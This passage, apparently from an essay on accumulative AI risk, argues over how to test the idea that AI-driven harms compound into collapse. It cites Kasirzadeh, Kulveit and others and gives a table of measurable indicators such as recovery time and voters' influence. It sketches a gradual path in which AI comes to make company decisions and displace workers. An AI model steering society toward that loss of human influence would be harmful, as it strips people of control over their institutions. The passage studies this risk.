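A polycrisis requires one failure to make another harder to fix, as when COVID-19 filled British hospitals and left little capacity for other patients. Failures can happen together without compounding in this way, for example if two services go down on Monday and are both back on Tuesday.

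Visible losses also tend to produce new rules, as the flash crash did. This objection works well against accumulation through outages and crashes, which everyone can see, but less well against trajectory neglect or a loss of influence that comes with rising incomes. Li and colleagues, who worry about gradual harms from chatbots, still note that a later intervention can correct an earlier mistake or weaken a harmful pattern.

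### What would count as evidence?

A theory that predicts collapse at an unknown threshold after an unknown number of harms is hard to refute, because bad years seem to support it and good years can be explained as temporary recoveries. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how society works and helps people decide what to monitor. Her reply is only partly convincing. Society's complexity is a reason to study interactions, but a model that could fit almost any history doesn't show which interactions are dangerous.

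More specific versions of this argument are easier to check. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws one gradual path as a flowchart, in which AI becomes more capable, companies use it widely, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford to live. This path would fail at an identifiable step if AI became widespread but people kept their jobs, or if they lost their jobs but still had an adequate income.

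Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how well elections still influence policy. Other useful measurements follow from the idea that damage slows repair.

| What to measure | Would support accumulation | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time after similar outages or market shocks | Gets longer as AI spreads | Stays level or gets shorter |
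| Effect of a shock in one industry on the others | Grows and lasts longer | Stays small or fades quickly |
| Trust in genuine warnings after a wave of fraud | Falls and stays low | Recovers |
| Repeat failures after a new rule | Become more common | Become rarer |
| Voters' influence where workers' share of income falls | Falls too | Holds steady |

Recovery time is an especially useful warning sign because it should lengthen before a collapse. In the invented country, the effect of a small extra shock shrinks by about 30% within a year if new damage is 4 points a year, but by only about 10% if it is 6. A researcher could see this slowdown while the country was still stable. A real slowdown might also have other causes, such as ageing equipment or budget cuts.

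Differences between countries could help separate these causes. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. If places that adopted AI faster recovered more slowly from similar shocks, and hadn't done so before adopting it, that would be much better evidence for accumulation than a rising count of incidents. Kulveit and colleagues would caution that competition might later force places that hold back to adopt AI too.
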